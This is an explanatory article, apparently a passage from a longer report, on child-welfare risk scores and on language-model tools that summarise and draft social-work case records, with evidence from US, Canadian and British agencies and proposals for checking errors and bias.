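Agencies also point out that parents were no better able to see how decisions were made before scores were introduced. Allegheny County reports that its staff, working without the tool, had screened out 27% of the highest-risk cases and screened in 48% of the lowest-risk ones. The county defines risk here by the model's own score, which favours the model, but only 1% of the investigations in the lowest-risk group led to foster care within two years. Many families were investigated for little apparent reason, and they could not see how the screener had made that decision.

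This is a good argument against assuming that human judgement is fairer, but a weaker one for secrecy. Researchers can use the records that scores leave to study thousands of decisions, as they did with Allegheny's racial gaps, but those records do not help a parent who cannot see them.

The county also worries that scores could stigmatise families, since any tool will sometimes give a high score to a family that doesn't need attention. This justifies keeping the score from investigators, schools and perhaps judges, who might treat it as proof, but not from the parents themselves. A better reason for caution is that parents might avoid mental health or addiction services if they learned that using them could raise their score. But parents who hear rumours of a secret score may avoid those services anyway.

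ACS says that its tools only help it choose cases for review, and that people make all the decisions. But a reviewer can direct investigators to interview more relatives or consult the agency's lawyers. ACS told The Markup that it had not studied how the reviews affect cases because an experiment wasn't feasible. That explanation is hard to accept, since the agency can review only about one investigation in 17. It could choose at random among cases near the cut-off and compare what happened in those it reviewed and those it didn't.

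### What better design could fix

Some of these objections are about how agencies have built and used the tools. Others would apply to any tool that ranks families by risk.

| Objection | What an agency could change | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Parents don't know about the score | Tell them, and show them their own records | They still can't refuse to be scored |
| Records are wrong or old | Add a correction process and expiry dates | Accurate, recent records still count |
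| Disability raises the score | Remove diagnoses and use of health services | Other data may still indicate a disability |
| Poverty raises the score | Remove benefits and neighbourhood data | Poorer families still have longer agency records |
| The agency should not rank families by risk | Nothing short of stopping | The whole objection |

Notice and correction seem worth adopting even without a trial, because they would cost relatively little and would treat parents more fairly whatever their effect on accuracy. The investigator could bring a notice to the first visit explaining that staff considered a computer model's output among other things, what kinds of records the model used, and how to report a mistake. Whether to notify families whose referrals were screened out is a harder decision. Most don't know that anyone reported them, and a letter could frighten them or lead to retaliation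 against the person suspected of calling.

A proposed New York State law, the Digital Fairness Act, would require agencies to tell people when they use an automated tool on them, let those people contest the decision, and carry out a civil rights audit before using a new tool.

### Oregon and New Zealand

Oregon stopped using its hotline tool in 2022 because of concerns about racial equity, soon after an Associated Press investigation of similar tools. California had already shelved a statewide pilot after an official report concluded that the tool wouldn't make children safer and might increase racial bias. Measured racial gaps narrowed in Allegheny after it introduced its tool. This doesn't mean Oregon was wrong to stop, because Oregon's tool and rules for using it were different and could have had different effects.

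In 2015, before New Zealand had a tool in use, Anne Tolley, then the social development minister, stopped a planned study in which officials would have scored newborn babies and waited to see whether the predictions came true. She wrote on the proposal that these were "children, not lab rats". Waiting without intervening would have given a clean test of the model, since any help for the babies could have prevented the outcomes it predicted, but it would also have left babies at home whom the model had marked as likely to be harmed. Testing a model on old records, as Allegheny did, avoids that problem but leaves open whether a government should score babies at all.

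### Using the data for something else

The parents and workers in the workshops run by Stapleton and colleagues mostly opposed existing risk models and proposed other uses for the data. Allegheny County replied that participants had not seen the evidence of narrower racial gaps, and that some of their complaints were about child welfare in general. Both points are fair, but better evidence on racial gaps would not address some participants' objection that the money spent on models should go to families.

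New York already has tools that resemble some of these proposals. One forecasts caseloads in each borough so that ACS can decide where to send new staff, and doesn't score any family. Another predicts which families receiving ACS services are likely to apply for a homeless shelter, to help the agency offer 100 housing vouchers. A third estimates the risk of repeat maltreatment among the families each outside provider serves, so that ACS can compare providers fairly. The last two still score families, although ACS uses the scores to offer help or judge providers.

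Help can also feel like surveillance when it comes from the same agency that investigates families. For *Calculated Risks*, Washington (2026) held three interviews with each of 12 Black parents affected by a New York model. Several said that being flagged by ACS had moved them up the queue for public housing, while others described coercive investigations, particularly where there was domestic violence. Because the agency doesn't disclose scores, the parents couldn't know which of these experiences the model had influenced. A family might welcome priority for housing and still object to having to go through child protection to get it.

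Another proposal from the workshops was to give advice to people who are thinking of making a report, which would avoid scoring families altogether. In the invented case, the teacher might have read in a guide that she should contact a childcare service before calling the hotline, unless she saw signs of immediate danger. The mother could then have got evening childcare without an investigation. But a teacher sees only part of a child's life, so some children who need an investigator will go unreported. Mandated reporters would also need a change in the law, or at least clear guidance on it, before they could safely follow such advice.

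## Do the same principles hold for language models that read and write case records?

Agencies have begun to use large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to summarise files and draft notes. A parent who disputes a record may therefore be disputing a sentence that no caseworker wrote. Mondaq's *Children's Social Care Needs Safer Data Sharing* reports on a late 2025 survey of English local authorities. Of the 110 that responded, 79% used AI of some kind in children's services, but only 4% had an AI strategy for those services.

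Research in Practice's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in case recording* (2025), written for the Department for Education, describes several such tools. One in North Yorkshire searches a child's records to answer a question in plain English, and another there does the same for law and policy. Other tools turn a recorded visit into a case note, an assessment or a care plan, or compare a finished plan with examples of good practice.

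These tools can affect a decision without recommending anything. If a summary leaves out an old injury, the team may decide as if it never happened. A language model's output is also harder to set aside than a score. A team that distrusts a score of 15 can still read the file, but if software wrote part of the file, the team may have nothing independent to compare it with. Durham University's *Ambient scribes as narrative technologies* makes a similar point about note-taking tools in medicine, which it describes as more like another clinician in the room than a stenographer because they select and reword what people say.

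### Tracking a family's progress

A large Canadian child welfare agency was concerned that it stayed involved with some families longer than necessary. For *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), Moon, Tamura and colleagues worked with its staff to see whether language models could help track cases. The researchers had 52,748 case notes on 720 families, an average of 73 per family, and the families' service plans. A plan sets broad objectives, such as a home where parents settle conflicts peacefully, and specific activities, such as a father learning to control his anger.

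To find out what the plans and notes were about, the researchers first used BERTopic, which groups texts with similar meanings, and then merged the results into 12 themes with help from agency staff. Nine of these, including health, housing and child custody, appeared in objectives, activities and notes alike. A language model, Llama 3.1, then labelled the themes in the notes on 100 families. In the shortest cases, work on the planned activities increased until the case closed. In the longest, the notes increasingly dealt with new problems that the plan didn't cover, such as a parent's drug use or arrest.

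This is useful to a manager who wants to know why a case has stalled. But the researchers only spot-checked the theme labels, and they relied on a person to pick out the notes that concerned the plan.

They also tested whether the model could do that sorting itself. For each note, Llama 3.1 wrote a summary and then answered yes or no to whether it showed work or progress on a particular activity. One researcher labelled about 6,000 notes by hand, consulting two colleagues at the agency about unclear ones. To compare the two sets of labels, the researchers used Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

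κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the shortest cases, the model and the researcher agreed on 80.4% of notes. They would have agreed on about 50.5% by chance, so kappa was (80.4 − 50.5)/(100 − 50.5), or 0.60. The last column of the table is calculated from the paper's other figures.

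| Length of case | Kappa | Irrelevant notes marked as relevant | Relevant notes missed | Share of marked notes that were irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 145 days | 0.60 | 27% | 14% | 21% |
| 146 to 232 days | 0.55 | 32% | 14% | 23% |
| 233 to 387 days | 0.40 | 47% | 15% | 26% |
| 388 days or more | 0.47 | 38% | 13% | 35% |

The model mostly erred by marking progress where there was none. In the longest cases, which the agency most wanted to understand, about a third of the notes it marked had nothing to do with the family's planned activities. A supervisor who relied on it could easily believe that a stalled case was progressing.

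Some errors had simple causes. If an activity mentioned a "safety plan", the model tended to accept any note about safety. The researchers had replaced people's names with labels to protect privacy, so the model also accepted notes in which the wrong parent did what the plan required. It missed a note about a mother's hospital stay because it didn't recognise the hospital's initials or "Form 1", a doctor's order for a psychiatric assessment.

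A better model might avoid many of these mistakes. The researchers chose the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 because it was small enough to run on the agency's own computers, which kept families' data there. Meta released it in 2024, and much stronger models are now available. A tool inside the agency's own system could also use real names. The results are therefore weak evidence of what the best current models can do. An agency should repeat the test with the model it plans to use and report the results for long cases separately.

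Other errors would be harder to remove because people disagreed about the right answer. One plan said the agency would help separated parents work with a mediator, but the caseworker reluctantly did the mediating instead. Agency staff thought managers might not count this as work on the plan, but could see why a frontline worker would. The agency would have to decide what counts before a more capable model could get such cases right.

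### Drafting reports and suggesting plans

In *Empowering Social Service with AI*, Tan, Soh and colleagues (2025) held workshops with 27 practitioners at two social service agencies in Southeast Asia, then built a prototype writing tool based on GPT-4. Users pasted in rough notes and chose whether to get a report in a standard format, an assessment of risks or strengths, or a plan based on a particular kind of therapy. Another 24 practitioners from the agency that worked with families tried it on their own anonymised cases.

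The workers were happy to let the tool do the paperwork. Several said they could copy and paste its reports, and others were willing to correct small errors, such as a client's nickname that it had misread. Many also liked its ideas about cases. A worker who had not attended training in cognitive behavioural therapy said the tool gave them a starting point for a treatment plan.

The risk in that example is that a worker who has never learned a therapy is poorly placed to spot a bad plan for it, whereas they could probably spot a bad summary of their last meeting with a client they know. Some senior staff in the workshops worried that juniors would stop thinking critically, and several participants feared that inexperienced workers would adopt poor suggestions without noticing. The study can't show how often this would happen, because the sessions lasted about an hour or less and nobody compared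 cases handled with and without the tool.

An agency could let a language model reformat notes for everyone, but show the model's assessment only after the worker has written their own, for the same reason that a screening team might record its view before opening a score.

### What British councils have measured

Note-taking tools record a conversation, transcribe it and rewrite it as an official document. They have spread faster than tools that assess cases. Meers, Leishman and Salter (2026) report in *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* that dozens of English authorities are piloting them.

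Most published results concern time. Somerset Council's *Somerset social workers save time on admin thanks to AI tool* covers a pilot of Magic Notes with 20 staff in children's services. In CELCIS's webinar *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, Stephen Morgan, who runs social work in Dumfries and Galloway, described his council's experience. News Anyway's *Government publishes first AI guidance for children's and adult social care* (2026) reports that the government cited a pilot in Swindon when it issued England's first national guidance on AI in social care on 20 November 2026.

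| Place | Service | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|
| Somerset | Children's social care | About 11 hours a week per practitioner; assessments and reports submitted 65% faster |
| Dumfries and Galloway | Adult protection | Up to nine hours a week on average |
| Swindon | Adult social care | 63% less administrative time; assessments written up in 1.5 hours instead of 4 |

Savings this large are possible, because British social workers in one survey spent 29 hours of a 45-hour week on computer work and paperwork. But practitioners reported Somerset's 11 hours themselves, and none of these accounts mentions a comparison group. HealthDay's *Trump And Kennedy Seek To Relax Safeguards For AI Healthcare Tools* (2026) reports that in a study of five hospitals, the doctors who used such tools the most saved just over half an hour a day. That is roughly a quarter of Somerset's figure, although the jobs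 are different.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects society, found a wider range of time savings. Its researchers interviewed 39 people, mostly social workers who used the tools, across 17 English and Scottish authorities, according to CASCAIDr (2026). Oliver Bruff, who worked on the study, told the CELCIS webinar that some social workers had halved their time on documents, while others occasionally saved two or three minutes. Some spent so long correcting drafts that they saved no time.

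The time these tools save doesn't always go to families. At one authority that bought a tool to reduce its backlog, staff saw more people but still worked long hours and had little time for each person. Elsewhere, staff used the time to go home at five. That is a benefit in a profession that struggles to keep staff, but a business case should not count it as extra visits to children. Many workers did say they listened better when they weren't taking notes.

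### The errors and who catches them

A worker who was present for the conversation can recognise some errors fairly easily. One draft in the Ada Lovelace study described suicidal thoughts that nobody had mentioned, and the social worker removed the reference before filing the record. Other drafts contained misspelt names or the names of the wrong people.

Errors of emphasis are harder to notice. Some drafts focused on the weather or a family's pets when the important point was that the parents' fights distressed a child. Morgan said the choice of template affects this, because a general template keeps small talk that a formal one drops. His council gave the supplier 10 or 20 anonymised examples of good notes to build its templates on. Tone can also be a problem. One social worker spent a lot of time rewriting a tool's language about children, which they called "horrific".

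Some biases are almost impossible to see without comparing many records. LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* describes a study of AI-generated summaries of case notes, in which words such as "disabled" and "complex" appeared more often for men than for women with similar needs. Each summary might still look reasonable to the worker who reads it. The study concerned adult care, but an agency could run the same check on children's records by changing only the sex or ethnicity in a set of notes and summarising them again.

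Councils rely on social workers to catch errors in AI drafts. In the Ada Lovelace interviews, some social workers checked drafts line by line, while others took two minutes to look for glaring errors before pasting the text into the record. Everyone was confident about their own checking, but some had seen what looked like AI errors in colleagues' records, so at least some of that confidence must be misplaced.

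As a second check, Dumfries and Galloway requires staff to edit every note and copy it into the record system themselves, and managers review records for signs that they are generic. Morgan said he would stop using the tool if it could write to the system directly. Some other councils are considering automating the copying, which would save a little time but remove a point at which staff would naturally stop and read the note.

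The public seems to care about checking too. Jed Meers of the University of York described an experiment in which English carers read one of three versions of a care assessment. Ratings fell sharply on nearly every measure when a tool took the notes and the text didn't mention anyone checking them. When a social worker did check them, the tool scored better than handwritten notes on transparency but worse on privacy and on treating the person as an individual.

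The evidence is much thinner for note-taking tools than for risk scores. Researchers have tested scores in randomised trials, whereas the British evidence on note-taking tools consists mainly of interviews and councils' own pilots. Bruff said it was difficult to tell how often errors reach the record, because councils mostly evaluate efficiency. A council could test whether the tool leads to more errors by giving it to a random half of its teams and having reviewers compare both halves' notes with recordings of the visits.

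### How a denial becomes an admission

In a variation on the invented case of the two siblings, the investigator records her visit with a note-taking tool. She asks the mother whether she goes out drinking at night. The mother answers, "My ex tells everyone I go out drinking. I've never left them for that. I'm at work." The television is on, and the transcript omits the first four words of her answer.

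| When | What happens | Who could catch the error |
|---|---|---|
| Day 2 | The draft note reads, "Mother reports that she goes out drinking." The investigator, with five other notes to approve, misses it. | The investigator, from memory |
| Day 40 | The assessment, drafted from the notes, refers to "acknowledged alcohol use". | A supervisor who opens the transcript |
| Day 92 | The supplier deletes the recording and transcript on schedule. | |
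| Month 8 | A neighbour reports the children playing outside late. A summary of the file lists "maternal alcohol misuse (admitted)". | The mother, if anyone asks her |
| Year 3 | Developers use the file to train a new risk model and code the mother as having a substance abuse problem. | Probably nobody |

The wording becomes more serious each time software or a person condenses it. By the eighth month, the screening team has a note and an assessment that agree, and may treat them as two pieces of evidence although both come from one bad transcript. The neighbour's call is vague, so the supposed admission might well decide whether the team sends someone.

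During the software fault in Allegheny, staff could disregard a wrong score because the case files were right. Here the error is in the file, so reading it carefully makes the mistake more convincing. The mother can deny the allegation, but according to the record she has already admitted it. The recording could have cleared her, but Dumfries and Galloway, for example, has its supplier delete transcripts within 90 days, which protects families' privacy but limits the time for finding mistakes.

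The effect on the new model depends on whether such errors are spread randomly across families. Suppose developers train it on notes from 10,000 visits. At 500 of the visits a parent admitted a drinking problem, and at 2,000 a parent denied one. If the tool turns 2% of denials into admissions and workers catch three quarters of those errors, ten false admissions remain. That is about 2% of all recorded admissions, which would hardly change the model. But transcription is less accurate for people with strong accents. If all ten errors were in the tenth of families whose speech the tool transcribes least accurately, those families would have about 50 true admissions and ten false ones. One in six would be wrong, and a model could learn to rate some of these parents as more dangerous than they are.

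### What the worker writes and signs

Workers should write down what a recording can't capture. In Verkkouutiset's *Asiantuntija tekoälystä sosiaalialalla*, the Finnish social work lecturer Katri Ylönen points out that these tools record what people say but not how they look or behave. A transcript wouldn't show, for example, that a child went quiet when a stepfather entered the room. Workers could describe such things aloud during the visit, but that would often be awkward, and Ylönen notes that many interpretations form only afterwards. Some British social workers already dictate notes in the car after a visit, which may be a good compromise.

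The worker should also write the judgement, meaning how much danger the child is in, what the agency should do and why. This part of the record is usually short, so having software draft it would save little time. Writing it also makes the worker think it through. If software drafts the reasons, a later reviewer can't tell whether they were the worker's own.

Every sentence the software drafts should link to its source. Clicking "Mother reports that she goes out drinking" would open that part of the transcript and play the recording, and the software would flag any sentence it couldn't match to a passage. A worker who read only the linked transcript would still miss the error about the mother, because the transcript contains it too. The agency could require workers to listen to the recording whenever a draft mentions an admission, a denial, a threat or an injury, and to quote the person's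 words. It could keep those clips for as long as the record itself and delete the rest of the recording.

Reading the key sentences back to the parent might be the best check. In North Tyneside and Northumberland, social workers piloted tablets on which they wrote records with children and families, who could see the text as it appeared. The mother would have objected at once to the sentence about drinking. Reading back wouldn't suit every visit, since it could put a child at risk if a violent adult were listening.

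When someone corrects a record, the agency should keep the draft, the approved version and the correction, with names and dates. It should also list every document that reused the sentence, so that it can correct the assessment, the summary and any training data as well as the original note. If the agency and the mother still disagree, her account should appear beside the disputed sentence wherever it is used. The agency should also tell the supplier about the error, as it would tell the designers of a score.

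A good record contains what the next worker needs, and a person who was there would accept it as accurate. Agencies can measure this by comparing a random sample of approved notes with the recordings and counting invented statements, missing facts and words attributed to the wrong person. Handwritten notes contain errors too, so agencies should check some of them in the same way if the family consents to a recording. Morgan said his own notes became shorter and less detailed as he got busier. The British government plans continuous automated tests of accuracy and bias for the transcription tool it is developing with housing officers, according to MHCLG Digital's *Building Local Transcribe for local government* (2026). Automated tests can cover far more notes than a person can, but people need to check a sample too, because a test that relies on the transcript would miss the mother's four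 lost words.

The social worker who was at the visit should sign the note, and the record should show which parts software drafted, so that a judge can decide how much weight to give them. But it is only fair to require a signature if the worker had time to check the note. If an investigator approves 15 notes a week, spending 20 minutes on each instead of two minutes would take an extra four and a half hours, less than half of the time Somerset reported saving. If managers use all the saved time to assign more cases, as some already do, they are choosing to leave workers only enough time for the two-minute check, and the agency should answer for the errors that get through. When the national guidance came out, Isabelle Trowler, the chief social worker for children in England, said that organisations "must take responsibility for governing, implementing and supporting its use". The guidance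 is not statutory, so each council will have to put that responsibility into its own rules.
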